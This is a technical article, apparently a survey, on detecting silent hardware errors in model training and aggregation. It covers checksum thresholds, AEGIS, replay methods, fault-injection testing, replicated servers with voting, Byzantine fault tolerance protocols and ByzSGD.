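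Khosla also found that a detector can miss the most obvious errors. A huge value can turn the discrepancy $r$ into "not a number", which makes the test $r > \tau$ false, so the detector raises no alarm. This bug lowered his measured detection rates by up to 14 percentage points until he found it. The server should raise an alarm whenever $r$ is not a finite number.

### Making the check more sensitive

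Checking the model in short blocks works better than using one checksum for all of it. When Khosla reduced each matrix to a single total, the detector caught none of 1,800 sign and mantissa flips and only 45% of single exponent flips. Gao and colleagues saw a similar effect on one kind of data, where they caught 40% of flips in the third-lowest exponent bit with rows of 256 numbers but none with rows of 4,096. For every 4,096 coordinates, a client can send three 64-bit numbers (a plain sum, a position-weighted sum and $a_k$), which adds about 0.3% to the size of a 16-bit update.

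Running the check before the server rounds its result to 16 bits also helps. According to Gao and colleagues, checking a matrix product while it is still in 32-bit form can detect errors about a thousand times smaller. The server can then repeat the rounding separately and compare the two copies bit for bit.

Integer addition avoids the trade-off because it involves no rounding. If clients convert their updates to integers, the server can add them up, weighted by example counts, and check the total before it divides. The threshold is then zero, so any single wrong coordinate raises an alarm. However, the updates lose some accuracy in the conversion.

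For floating-point updates, the operator has to calibrate the threshold on the server itself. Gao and colleagues recommend running 100,000 trials at typical sizes and setting the threshold 20% above the largest discrepancy. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a tool for finding software bugs in distributed training, runs a trusted program twice, the second time with inputs changed by about one rounding error. The difference between the two runs shows how much the calculation amplifies rounding. An operator could do the same with stored client updates, and should recalibrate when the number of clients changes, since quadrupling the number of terms in each sum halved the typical relative discrepancy in Khosla's tests.

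### How AEGIS separates suspicion from proof

A tight threshold produces false alarms, which matter less if the system can cheaply find out whether each alarm is real. AEGIS, the detector that Lei and colleagues ran on language-model training at ByteDance, works this way. It handles a matrix multiplication as follows:

1. As soon as the GPU finishes the multiplication, AEGIS computes the checksum in two ways, using the 32-bit totals that the GPU holds before it rounds the result to bfloat16.
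2. If the discrepancy exceeds the current threshold, AEGIS saves the row with the largest error and the input needed to recompute it. It then doubles the threshold, and halves it again after a quiet period.
3. Training continues while the saved task waits in a queue. When the GPU is idle, usually because it needs data from another GPU, AEGIS repeats the suspicious calculation. A short reserved period at the end of each training step takes care of the remaining tasks.
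4. AEGIS compares the old and new results bit for bit. If they differ, it reports a confirmed error, so that the operator can remove the GPU and return to an earlier checkpoint.

The last comparison needs no tolerance as long as the software fixes the order of every operation, because healthy hardware then gives identical results.

AEGIS also uses calculations that training already performs twice. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recompute them later. AEGIS reduces each version to a short fingerprint and compares the two. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents, while the checksums and their related warnings found six. When Lei and colleagues ran AEGIS ten times on each of eight machines with known faults, it caught all eight, though no single method did so alone.

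With checksums on every covered multiplication, AEGIS slowed training by 2.35% on average. ByteDance reduced this to 0.86% by running the checksums on only a sample of calculations. Sampling works reasonably well for permanent defects, which keep producing errors, but can miss one-off errors. A system that checks a tenth of its calculations misses nine out of ten one-off errors, and a permanent defect produces ten errors on average before a check catches one.

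In a test with artificial errors, the errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for checksums of the rounded bfloat16 results to match the detection rate of the 32-bit version. In production, the 32-bit version caught all the faults that the checksums confirmed.

Other evidence on checksums is less encouraging. Khosla reports that when Ma and colleagues tried them in 32-bit arithmetic on their 15 defective nodes, the checksums missed the corruption on 14. Ma and colleagues thought the errors were small enough to pass as rounding. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest instead that the faults lay outside the matrix units, where the checksums could not detect them. If that is right, checksums should work better in an aggregator, because most of its work is averaging and a single checksum identity covers all of the averaging.

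### What carries over to an aggregator

A quick check followed by an exact replay suits an aggregator well. The server can run the checksum before it sends out the new model, then repeat the whole average while the clients train, since it usually has plenty of idle time then. Sampling makes little sense for a server with many clients, because the full check takes so little compute.

To replay the sum, the server must have kept the clients' updates. Many servers save memory by adding each update to a running total and then discarding it, because storing a hundred updates of a billion 32-bit numbers each takes 400 gigabytes in total. A server that has discarded the updates can ask the clients to resend the affected block, but on a phone network some of them will have disconnected by then.

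The server must also add the updates in the same order when it recomputes the sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A server that adds updates as they arrive needs to record their order, or recomputing the sum will raise false alarms.

AEGIS's most productive method, comparing repeated calculations, does not suit an aggregation server, which normally computes each average once. Its fingerprints can also miss errors, a flaw that matters for large models. They combine numbers with exclusive-or, so two flips of the same bit position in different numbers cancel out. A cryptographic hash of the result would avoid this. For a single server, a fixed, calibrated threshold is safer than AEGIS's adjustable one, because a defect that keeps causing alarms would also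 keep raising the adjustable threshold.

In all-reduce, where each worker sums one slice of the gradients, a separate checksum for each slice also shows which worker to suspect.

### Recomputing on the same device or on another

Recomputing the sum on the same machine is convenient because the data are already there, but a permanent defect can produce the same wrong answer again. Recomputing it on another device avoids this, but the server has to send that device all the updates, or at least the suspicious block.

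NVIDIA's *core.rerun_state_machine*, a module of its Megatron training library, repeats a training step on the same GPU when a result looks wrong, for example because the loss is "not a number" or far above its usual range. If the module gets the same result, it saves a checkpoint and repeats the step on a different GPU.

| Second run on the same GPU | Run on a different GPU | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
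| Different result | Not needed | Transient error |
| Same result | Different result | Persistent error |
| Same result | Same result | The calculation was correct |

The software can mistake a permanent defect for a transient error. A GPU that fails only occasionally, like those at ByteDance, would probably pass the second run, so a "transient" label is no reason to keep a device in service.

The module repeats only the current step, so it cannot trace a strange result to an error in an earlier step. It also acts only on results that look suspicious, and most of ByteDance's incidents produced no visible failure. An aggregator should repeat a round whenever a checksum fails, or repeat every round.

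For a bit-for-bit comparison, the other device should be the same model and run the same software, since different chips may add numbers in a different order. Khosla got identical results from repeated runs on one GPU, but he warns against assuming this for other hardware or software versions. Ma and colleagues always ran the comparison on the healthy machine, which is sensible because a defective server could also get the comparison wrong.

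Google's experience shows that frequent false alarms are acceptable if repeating a step takes little time. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a training run in which Google immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements, then compared checksums from each device to find the source. Google repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or roughly one corrupted step in 6,700. The other 94% were false alarms, but each added only about one extra step. On earlier runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours.

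### ByteRobust's replay

When a cluster produces a wrong result and no checksum identifies the source, engineers have to search for the faulty machine. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes ByteRobust, which searches by replaying a smaller version of the training job on groups of machines. It divides the machines into groups in two different ways. The faulty machine should spoil the result of one group in each division, so engineers look for the machine that belongs to both of those groups.

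In an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, ByteRobust first forms six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group containing machines 12 to 15 gives a wrong result. It then groups every sixth machine together, and the group containing machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups, so two rounds of replays are enough to identify it. The groups in each round can run at the same time.

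The method assumes that only one machine is faulty and that its fault appears in both rounds. If machines 8 and 13 were both faulty, healthy machine 14 would also be in a failed group both times. Intermittent faults are a bigger problem. A single replay would usually have found nothing on the ByteDance GPU that spoiled only one of 50 identical training runs.

ByteRobust therefore uses the replay as a last resort, after hardware tests, a restart and a return to older software have failed. Across 19 large training jobs, only 1.23% of failures required it. Incidents in which values became "not a number", which may lead to a replay, took 71 minutes on average to resolve and up to two hours. AEGIS avoids most of the search for faulty hardware because it identifies the GPU that performed each suspicious calculation. A single aggregator needs no such search, though an operator with a pool of aggregation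 servers could use the same grouping.

### Testing a detector before relying on it

Hardware faults are too rare in normal use for the operator to test a detector without creating them. A useful test measures how many errors the detector catches, how often it raises a false alarm, and how long it takes. The operator should decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results, as Khosla did.

An operator can first measure the false alarm rate by replaying stored rounds on a healthy machine, without injecting errors, and dividing the number of alarms by the number of rounds. If $N$ rounds produce no alarms, the true rate is probably below $3/N$ (with 95% confidence). An operator who wants no more than one false alarm in 10,000 rounds of training would therefore need about 30,000 error-free rounds without an alarm. These should include rounds from the start of training, because at least three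 of AEGIS's 21 outlier warnings, which flag a GPU whose discrepancies are far above those of its peers, came during the warm-up phase and may well have been false.

A test of the detector should flip one bit at a time, at every position in the number format, both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. With 200 trials per position, the standard error of the detection rate is about three percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that the detector catches at least 99% of flips at some position, it must catch all of about 300 flips there. The detection rate should be reported for each position, along with the largest undetected error, because an average over all 32 bits would mostly reflect harmless flips in the mantissa.

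Where an error is injected matters as much as which bit is changed. Khosla changed only finished results, so his figures leave out errors that occur during a calculation. Altenbernd and colleagues altered the inputs of individual GPU instructions, which lets an error spread more realistically. For an aggregator, the operator should inject errors into a received update, the running total, the finished mean and the stored checksum, and also into the model after the check. The detector will miss errors injected after the check, so the outgoing copy needs its own protection. The operator should also confirm that each injected error changed the stored number, since rounding can remove a small one.

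Flipping single bits is a fair test for a CPU, but less so for a GPU. A GPU test should also replace values with zero, flip several bits at once and corrupt values at regular intervals, to match the patterns that Tung and colleagues found. Setting a whole block to zero is also useful, because the checksum detects this only if the block's true sum is clearly different from zero.

NVIDIA's module includes an error injector that sets the result of the comparison between runs to a mismatch or a match. This tests whether the software responds correctly to a fault, but doesn't test whether it can detect one.

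When operators test a detector by injecting errors, they should record the delay between each error and its alarm, and whether the alarm came before the server sent out the model. They should repeat the test with a fault that appears in only one round in a hundred, since a detector that runs only a sample of its checks may take a very long time to catch it. If the alarm comes before the model goes out, the server only has to recompute the average. If it comes while the clients are training, they lose a round of work. If it comes later than that, the operator has to go back to an older copy of the model.

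## Running the aggregation on several servers and voting on the result

An operator can have several servers compute the new model and compare their results. This takes far more computing resources than checking one server's result with a checksum, but it also works for the median, Adam and any other calculation that always gives the same output for the same input.

Two servers can only reveal a mismatch, after which the operator has to repeat the round. With three, two matching results outvote a wrong one and training continues without a pause. Keeping the third server on standby uses less computing. *ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT Execution* (Wood, Singh and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that runs just enough servers to reveal a fault and wakes the others only when something fails. To tolerate one faulty server, it normally runs two. In an aggregation service, the third server would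 need the round's updates, so the first two would have to keep them until they had compared results.

### How often a vote of three fails

Suppose each server gives a wrong result in a given round with probability $p$, independently of the others. There are three ways to pick two servers, and the chance that a particular pair is wrong while the third server is right is $p^2(1-p)$. The chance that all three are wrong is $p^3$. The chance that at least two are wrong is therefore

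$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3$$

For $p = 0.001$ this is 0.000002998, or about once in 334,000 rounds, compared with once in 1,000 rounds for a single server. Even then, the clients receive a wrong model only if two servers make exactly the same error. If the errors differ, no two results match and the operator has to repeat the round.

Two servers protect the model at least as well as three, because a wrong result would be accepted only if both made the same error. If each server errs with probability $p = 0.001$ per round, this happens at most once in a million rounds ($p^2$). A third server reduces interruptions, since two servers would disagree about once in 500 rounds.

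The formula also assumes that all the servers are equally likely to fail, but the incidents at ByteDance came from permanent defects in a few GPUs. If one of the three servers has a defect that spoils every round, the vote succeeds only when both of the others return correct results, so it fails about once in 500 rounds. An operator should therefore replace a server soon after it is outvoted, even though training seems unharmed.

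### Errors that all the servers share

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the servers' errors are independent. If 1% of a server's errors came from a cause that affected all three servers at once, these shared errors would defeat the vote once in 100,000 rounds, more than three times as often as independent errors would.

A software bug is the most obvious fault that the servers can share. Suppose the aggregation program adds up the clients' example counts in a signed 32-bit integer, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. A hundred clients with 30 million examples each have three billion in total, so the sum overflows and becomes negative. All three servers then divide by the same negative number and produce the same wrong model, which the vote accepts.

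A bad update defeats the vote in the same way, because every server averages it correctly and gets the same wrong model.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) recommends giving each server a different implementation of the program, operating system and administrator, mainly to defend against attackers. A 2020 blog post about the paper, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, cautions that this is difficult and not always effective, because developers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places.

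Separate implementations of an aggregator also make results harder to compare, because two correct programs may round differently. It is easier to vary things that don't affect the arithmetic, such as the building, the power supply and the batch of hardware. It also helps to install new software on one server a week before the other two, because a new bug will then probably show up when the other two outvote that server.

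### Who counts the votes

A separate machine that compared the three models and passed on the winner would be a new single point of failure. According to *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003), designers usually avoid this by placing a vote counter with each client. If one client miscounts, only that client gets a wrong model.

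The clients don't have to download three models to do this. They can compare cryptographic hashes, which are short values computed from a file. The common SHA-256 function gives a hash of 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The vote could work as follows:

1. Each server hashes its new model and signs the hash together with the round number.
2. The client collects the signed hashes and looks for one that at least two of the three servers have signed.
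3. The client downloads the model from one of those servers and hashes it.
4. If the hash matches, the client starts training. Otherwise it tries another server.

In general, a client needs $f+1$ matching hashes, where $f$ is the largest number of servers that may be faulty, so that at least one hash comes from a correct server. The round number prevents a faulty server from presenting an old model as the new one. The procedure also catches transmission errors and stops a server from giving different models to different clients.

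Hashing takes little time. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) hashed a language model with a billion parameters and its optimiser state, roughly 12 GB of data, in about 2.5 seconds on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. At that speed, hashing a 2 GB model would take about half a second.

### Agreeing on the same updates

The hashes match only if the models are identical bit for bit, so all the servers must average the same updates. Ordinary network delays can prevent this. If one client's update reaches two servers just before the deadline and the third server just after it, two servers average 100 updates and the third averages 99. The third server is outvoted even though it computed its average correctly. If a different update also arrives late at one of the other two, all three models differ and none has a majority.

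The servers therefore need consensus, a protocol that lets the correct machines agree on one value even if some machines are faulty. They can run it on a list of client identities and update hashes instead of on the updates themselves. With 8 bytes for each identity and 32 for each hash, a list of 100 clients takes 4 kB. The hash should also cover the client's example count, because a different count would change the mean.

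*Fantastyc* (Boitier, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2024) describes a federated learning system that works this way. Each client signs its update and sends it to every server. A server that accepts the update puts it in a shared store and sends the other servers a signed hash. Once $f+1$ servers have signed the same hash, at least one correct server has stored the update, so any server that missed it can fetch it.

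When a server has enough of these certified updates, it proposes them as the list for the round by sending them to a blockchain, a shared record that many machines extend by consensus. The blockchain puts the proposals in order, and every server uses the first valid one.

The list also protects the vote from a faulty client that sends a different update to each server, which would otherwise leave the vote without a majority. The servers use only updates whose hashes are on the list, and they can check each copy against its hash.

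### Adding in the same order

The servers must also add the updates in the same order, as a single server must when it recomputes a sum, because floating-point addition is not associative. Suppose three clients send 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the servers use 64-bit arithmetic. A server that adds the numbers in that order gets 0.6000000000000001, while a server that adds 0.2 and 0.3 before adding 0.1 gets 0.6. The difference is too small to affect training, but it gives the two servers completely different hashes, so the vote will fail.

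This problem also occurs when replicating many other applications. Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić note in *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (2016) that the established replication method inherently requires a deterministic program, one that always gives the same result for the same input.

An aggregation server can meet this requirement by adding the updates in the order of the agreed list. Arun and colleagues used the same principle for whole training runs with RepOps, a library of reproducible operations. In a matrix multiplication, each output is a sum of many products. RepOps lets the GPU compute different outputs in parallel, but it adds each output's products one at a time in a fixed order.

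RepOps can slow training. It increased the time to train a Llama model with a billion parameters by 67% on an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, and by 374% on a T4, which has less memory. On the A100, it increased the training time of DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, by 312%.

An aggregator should lose much less speed, because each parameter of the mean is a separate sum of perhaps 100 terms and the server can still process millions of parameters in parallel. Storage is a larger problem, because the server has to keep every update until the list is final, much as it does for a replay. Different kinds of hardware must also round in the same way, which is why RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic so far.

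The order no longer matters if the clients convert their updates to integers, as they can do for checksums. It also doesn't matter for the median of an odd number of values, because picking the middle value involves no rounding.

*Fantastyc* instead tolerates small differences. Boitier and colleagues observed disparities of "up to three decimal places" between models that servers computed from identical inputs. Their servers therefore send one another complete models, and each server signs the hash of any model within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of its own.

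The tolerance $\epsilon$ is difficult to choose. If it is too small, correct servers reject one another's models and training stops, but if it is too large, real errors get through. A malicious server could also add an error slightly smaller than $\epsilon$ in every round when the clients use its model.

### Settling a dispute between two providers

A vote needs a correct majority, but a system that can investigate disagreements needs only one correct machine. Arun and colleagues, most of them at the company Gensyn, designed Verde for customers who rent computing power from providers they don't trust. The customer gives the same training job to two or more providers and gets the right result if at least one of them is honest. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out which provider is wrong:

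1. The providers save checkpoints during training and send the referee their hashes. The referee finds the first checkpoint on which they differ. The providers then repeat the training just before it with more closely spaced checkpoints, until only one training step is in dispute.
2. Each provider sends hashes that describe every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, with its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
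3. If the providers agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee repeats that one operation and rejects the wrong answer.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, the providers repeat 1/20 + 1/400 + … of the job, or about 5%. With 100 checkpoints they repeat about 1%, but storage for a model with eight billion parameters rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. Checking one operation takes the referee about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

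The same idea would be simpler for an aggregator, because a round has only one step. Two servers and a small referee could do the job of three servers. The two servers would hash their models in 1 MB blocks. If one of the 2,000 blocks in a 2 GB model differed, the referee would need only the corresponding block of each client's update, which is 100 MB for 100 clients instead of 200 GB. The clients would also have to hash their updates in blocks, so that the referee could check that it had received the real data.

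Verde depends on exact arithmetic, since rounding differences would otherwise cause disputes between honest providers. It also can't help if all the providers return the same wrong result, because there is no dispute to settle. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, as they might if they all used the same data centre.

### How many servers are enough

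Keeping several servers identical from round to round is an example of state machine replication, which Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* describes as a general method for building fault-tolerant services. The servers start in the same state, process the same inputs in the same order and run a deterministic program, so they reach the same new state. An aggregator's state is everything it carries into the next round, including the model and momentum. A server that returns after a repair has to copy all of this state and check the copy against hashes from the other servers.

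The number of servers needed depends on whether they have already agreed on the inputs. If they have, and at most $f$ of the $n$ servers are faulty, a client needs $f+1$ matching hashes. The faulty servers may send nothing, so the $n-f$ correct ones must be able to supply these hashes alone. This requires $n-f \ge f+1$, or $n \ge 2f+1$, so tolerating one faulty server requires three servers in total.

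Agreeing on the inputs takes more servers if there is no limit on how long a message may take. Castro and Liskov explain that if up to $f$ of the $n$ servers are faulty, a server can't wait for more than $n-f$ replies, because the other $f$ may never come. But the missing replies may be from correct servers that are slow, and $f$ of the replies that arrived may be from faulty ones. The remaining $n-2f$ replies must outnumber those from faulty servers, so $n-2f > f$, or $n \ge 3f+1$, which means that tolerating one faulty server takes four servers in total.

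Lecture notes from the University of Washington give an example of how a system of three servers can fail when one of them, S1, is faulty. All three servers store the value A. A client replaces A with B. S1 and S2 confirm the change, but S3 never receives the message. When the client later requests the value, S2 misses the request. S3 returns A because it still stores A, and S1 incorrectly returns A too. The client accepts the outdated value because the two replies match.

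With four servers, of which at most one is faulty, the client waits for three matching replies. Any two groups of three servers share at least two members, and at least one of those is correct. If one group has recorded B, any other group therefore includes a correct server that has also recorded B, so the client cannot get three replies of A.

Castro and Liskov's protocol reaches agreement in three steps. One server, the primary, proposes a list. The others check it and tell every server which proposal they received. A server that has the proposal and $2f$ matching confirmations announces that it is ready to commit, and it uses the list once it has $2f+1$ such announcements. If the primary stalls, the others replace it. With four servers and no faults, one agreement takes 24 short messages.

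| Task | Servers needed | To tolerate one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a wrong result | $f+1$ | 2 |
| Outvote a wrong result when the inputs are already agreed | $2f+1$ | 3 |
| Agree on the inputs when messages may take any length of time | $3f+1$ | 4 |

Yin and colleagues showed that one group of machines can agree on the inputs and another can do the computation. This suits an aggregator well because four small machines can agree on the 4 kB list, and only the three large servers that compute the mean need the updates.

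Fewer servers are enough under stronger assumptions. If servers can only crash, a protocol such as Raft tolerates $f$ crashes with $2f+1$ servers. If every message arrives within a known time, the system can tolerate Byzantine faults in just under half of the servers, according to *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019). Assuming such a time limit may be reasonable for accidental faults within one data centre. It is riskier when there may be an attacker, because Castro and Liskov warn that an attacker could delay messages from correct servers until the others exclude them as faulty.

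### The bandwidth for 100 clients and a 2 GB model

If 100 clients each send a 2 GB update to one server, they upload 200 GB per round, and sending it to three servers raises this to 600 GB. A client with a 100 Mbit/s connection then needs eight minutes to upload instead of two minutes and 40 seconds. Downloads hardly change, because each client still fetches only one model, plus a few hashes.

The clients can avoid the extra uploads by sending each update to one server, which forwards it to the other two. The client's signature lets those servers check that the update has not changed on the way.

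| Traffic per round | One server | Three servers | Three servers with forwarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads from clients | 200 GB | 600 GB | 200 GB |
| Forwarding between servers | 0 | 0 | 400 GB |
| Downloads by clients | 200 GB | 200 GB | 200 GB |

Forwarding updates between servers makes sense when the servers have much faster connections than the clients, as they usually do in federated learning. If a server fails to forward an update, the client has to send it to another server. Running two servers with a third on call requires 400 GB of uploads in a normal round.

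Replication also weakens privacy, because every server that computes the mean holds a copy of every update. Yin and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants confidential data needs to break into only the weakest server.

### Whether full replication is practical

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call state machine replication "impractical" for distributed learning because the servers would have to agree on the order of all model updates. This would mean frequently exchanging gradients and parameters, which can be several hundred megabytes in size, over a network that already limits training speed. They also consider replication unnecessary because training aims to produce an accurate model, not identical copies, and their own method, ByzSGD, lets the servers' models differ slightly. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) had already dismissed state machine replication as unsatisfactory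 in realistic settings.

Sending updates to several servers adds traffic, but ByzSGD does this too. Its workers send every gradient to all the servers, and it needs at least five servers to tolerate one faulty one. Consensus adds very little traffic if the servers agree only on hashes. Castro and Liskov kept large requests out of their ordering messages in 1999, and their replicated file service was only 3% slower than a standard one. The stronger part of the objection is the time that servers spend waiting for agreement.

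Boitier and colleagues measured this delay with 50 clients and with servers in up to four regions of the world, on connections of 3 to 10 Mbit/s. The table gives the total time for 500 rounds:

| Servers | 6 KB model | 12 MB model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| 4 | 45 minutes | 5 hours |
| 16 | 197 minutes | 13 hours |

For the 12 MB model, going from one server to four added 47%, or about 12 seconds, to each round. The relative increase was much larger for the tiny model because the blockchain takes about the same time regardless of model size.

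Part of the delay comes from the tolerance $\epsilon$, which requires the servers to send one another complete models. With exact arithmetic, they could exchange only hashes. Sending the models took longer as the number of servers grew, while voting took almost no time. The percentages may not apply to a 2 GB model, which is more than 160 times larger than the largest one tested.

Other blockchain designs have had longer delays. In *Lightweight Blockchain-empowered Secure and Efficient Federated Edge Learning*, Jin, Hu and colleagues had a committee recompute each new model and accept it if more than two-thirds of members agreed. *LiFeChain* (2025) uses a similar threshold. In one of Jin and colleagues' image-recognition tests, voting took 92 of the 101 seconds per round with 15 members, and 185 of 193 with 30.

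That is about six seconds per member, even though each compressed update was only about 150 kB. But the whole simulation ran on one machine, so a committee of separate servers might be faster. Tolerating one faulty server also requires a committee of only four.

*FWeb3* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single aggregator with committees of 5, 15 and 25. The committees consistently took longer, and the gap grew with their size, so the designers kept a single aggregator as the default. In that mode, the blockchain records a reference to each model and pays the clients, but no other server checks the aggregator's arithmetic. A product described as using a blockchain may therefore be unable to detect a wrong sum.

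Even with one aggregator, blockchain transactions took 33 of the 153 seconds per round in a test with 20 clients spread across the internet. At prices from February 2026, the transactions would have cost about $0.58 per round.

Storing whole models on a blockchain takes much more space than storing hashes. *LiteChain* (2025) describes a 26.3 MB file that grew to 147.24 MB because the system had to split it across several blocks with separate signatures. At that ratio, a 2 GB model would take up about 11 GB per round on every machine that kept the full record.

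An early paper, *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (2020), suggested keeping the files with a trusted storage provider and only their addresses on the blockchain. This brings back a central machine that can fail or change a file. Recording the files' hashes on the blockchain as well would at least reveal any change.

A blockchain can require very little computing power. In *UnifyFL* (2025), the blockchain software used 0.2% of the processor and 6 MB of memory, and the load stayed constant up to 60 clients. Delay and fees are therefore more likely to rule out a blockchain than a lack of computing power.

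A blockchain is most useful when the servers belong to parties that don't trust one another, but even then it may be unnecessary. *SoK* (2024), a survey of verifiable federated learning between organisations, found no strong need for decentralised infrastructure in that setting, because at least one participant usually wants the trained model. It also describes the infrastructure's cost as a critical limitation. An operator who owns all the servers can run a consensus protocol like Castro and Liskov's directly, without paying fees or waiting for blocks.

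Whether the delay is acceptable depends mostly on how long a round lasts. The 12 seconds that *Fantastyc* added would lengthen a ten-minute federated round by 2%, but they would more than triple a five-second training step in a data centre. Servers in the same building can agree much faster than servers on different continents, but they would still have to receive every worker's gradient at every step. On a network that is already full, that traffic would slow training more than the consensus would.

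## Replicated servers that stay close without agreeing exactly

Exact replication requires the servers' models to match bit for bit, but training doesn't need that precision. Each gradient comes from a random sample of the data, so two healthy runs that use the data in different orders end up with different parameters and usually about the same accuracy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore consider protecting training from faulty machines an easier problem than consensus, since the servers' models only need to stay close to one another.

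Computer scientists have studied this weaker goal, called approximate agreement, since the 1980s. Even when some machines are faulty, the correct ones must end up with values within a required distance of each other and within the range of their starting values. A faulty machine may still influence where in that range they end up.

### How ByzSGD works

ByzSGD, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues presented in 2020, uses several servers that start from the same random parameters. Each round has four steps:

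1. Every server sends its model to every worker.
2. Each worker waits for a fixed number of models, takes the median of each parameter separately, and computes a gradient from the resulting model.
3. The worker sends this gradient to every server.
4. Each server waits for a fixed number of gradients, averages the subset that lie closest together, and updates its own model.

The servers don't communicate with one another during these steps, and their models drift apart because each server uses the gradients that reach it first. So every $T$ rounds, they exchange models. Each server takes the median of the first few to arrive, parameter by parameter, and continues training from the result. In most of the experiments, $T$ was 333.

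The workers' median keeps a faulty server from corrupting the gradients in any round, and the servers' median brings the correct models closer together again.

### One exchange between five servers

Suppose servers A, B, C and D are correct and hold the values 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.60 for some parameter. Server E is faulty and sends 9 to A and B but −9 to C and D. As in consensus, a server can't wait for a reply from every other server, so each one uses its own model and the first three to arrive from the others. The median of four values is halfway between the middle two.

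| Server | Values it uses, in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 9 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.50, 0.52, 0.60, 9 | 0.56 |
| C | −9, 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51 |
| D | −9, 0.52, 0.54, 0.60 | 0.53 |

The correct servers' values were up to 0.10 apart before the exchange and are at most 0.05 apart after it. If the servers had taken means, A would have 2.64 and C would have −1.86.

A faulty server can do more harm with plausible values than with extreme ones. Suppose servers A and B hold 0.50, C and D hold 0.60, and the faulty server E sends each of them a copy of its own value. If A also receives the values from B and C, it has 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.60, including its own, and its median stays at 0.50. If C receives the values from D and A, its median stays at 0.60, so the exchange doesn't narrow the gap. But if C and D both happen to receive the values from A and B, their medians fall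 to 0.55 and the gap halves.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that an exchange never widens the total gap between the correct servers and narrows it on average. The second result assumes that every possible combination of message arrivals has some chance of occurring. This is reasonable for accidental faults on an ordinary network, but it would fail against an attacker who could selectively delay messages to keep the gap from narrowing.

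### Why one faulty server requires five

If $f$ of the $n$ servers may be faulty, a server can count on receiving only $n-f$ models. The median of $2f+1$ models would stay within the range of the correct values, because most of the models are correct. But with $f=1$, a server would use only three models, and a faulty server could keep that server's value from ever changing by sending the same value back. For example, if the server holds 0.60, a correct server sends 0.50 and the faulty server sends 0.60, the median is still 0.60.

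ByzSGD requires one more correct model to prevent this. With 0.60, a false 0.60 and two correct values of 0.50, the median moves to 0.55. The servers must therefore be able to wait for $2f+2$ models, so $n-f \ge 2f+2$, or

$$n \ge 3f+2$$

Replication without exact agreement needs five servers to tolerate one faulty server, eight to tolerate two and eleven to tolerate three. Exact replication can outvote one faulty server using three large servers, plus four small machines to agree on the list of updates.

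The rule in step 4 also sets a minimum number of workers. If $f_w$ of the $n_w$ workers may be faulty, the rule needs $2f_w+1$ gradients, so $n_w - f_w \ge 2f_w+1$, or $n_w \ge 3f_w+1$. To tolerate one faulty server and three faulty workers, a system needs at least five servers and ten workers.

### What the proof assumes

Training keeps creating new differences between the servers while the medians remove old ones. For a round that ends with an exchange, El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive this bound on the average gap:

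$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{t+1}] \le \left(1+3d\eta l-\frac{\rho}{4}\right)\Delta_t + 6d\eta h\sigma$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the sum, over all $d$ parameters, of the largest difference between correct servers in each parameter, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The constant $l$ limits how fast the gradient changes as the parameters change, $\rho$ is the smallest probability of any combination of arrivals, $h$ is the number of correct workers, and $\sigma$ limits the noise in their gradients. The term $\rho/4$ comes from the medians, and the last term is the new disagreement that each round adds. The gap falls towards zero as the learning rate does, but some gap always remains if the learning rate is constant.

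The bound is of little use for large models. Under this bound, the medians outweigh the growth in the gap only if $\eta < \rho/(12dl)$. With a billion parameters, $l=1$ and $\rho=0.01$, the learning rate would have to be below about $8\times10^{-13}$, which is far too small for training. ByzSGD might still work on such a model, but an operator would have to rely on experiments instead of the proof.

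The proof also assumes that the true gradient is larger than a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. The gradient becomes small near an optimum, so the guarantee stops holding before training has fully converged.

ByzSGD also assumes that all workers' data come from the same distribution. Suppose each worker is a hospital and one of them treats mostly children. That hospital's gradients may be correct but unusual, and the rule in step 4 may discard them as if they were faulty. Servers that receive gradients from different hospitals will also drift apart faster. ByzSGD therefore suits a data centre, where the operator can shuffle the data between workers, better than it suits most federated learning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave the case of differing distributions as an open question.

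### Downloading and testing a single model

A worker in the basic version needs models from at least four of five servers in every round. If every message arrives within a known time, ByzSGD lets the worker download one model and test it instead. The idea first appeared in LiuBei, an earlier design from *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019). It works as follows:

1. The worker predicts the next model by applying its own latest gradient to its current model.
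2. It downloads a model from one server, choosing a different server each round, and computes a gradient from it.
3. It checks whether the gradient has changed by a normal amount for a step of that length.
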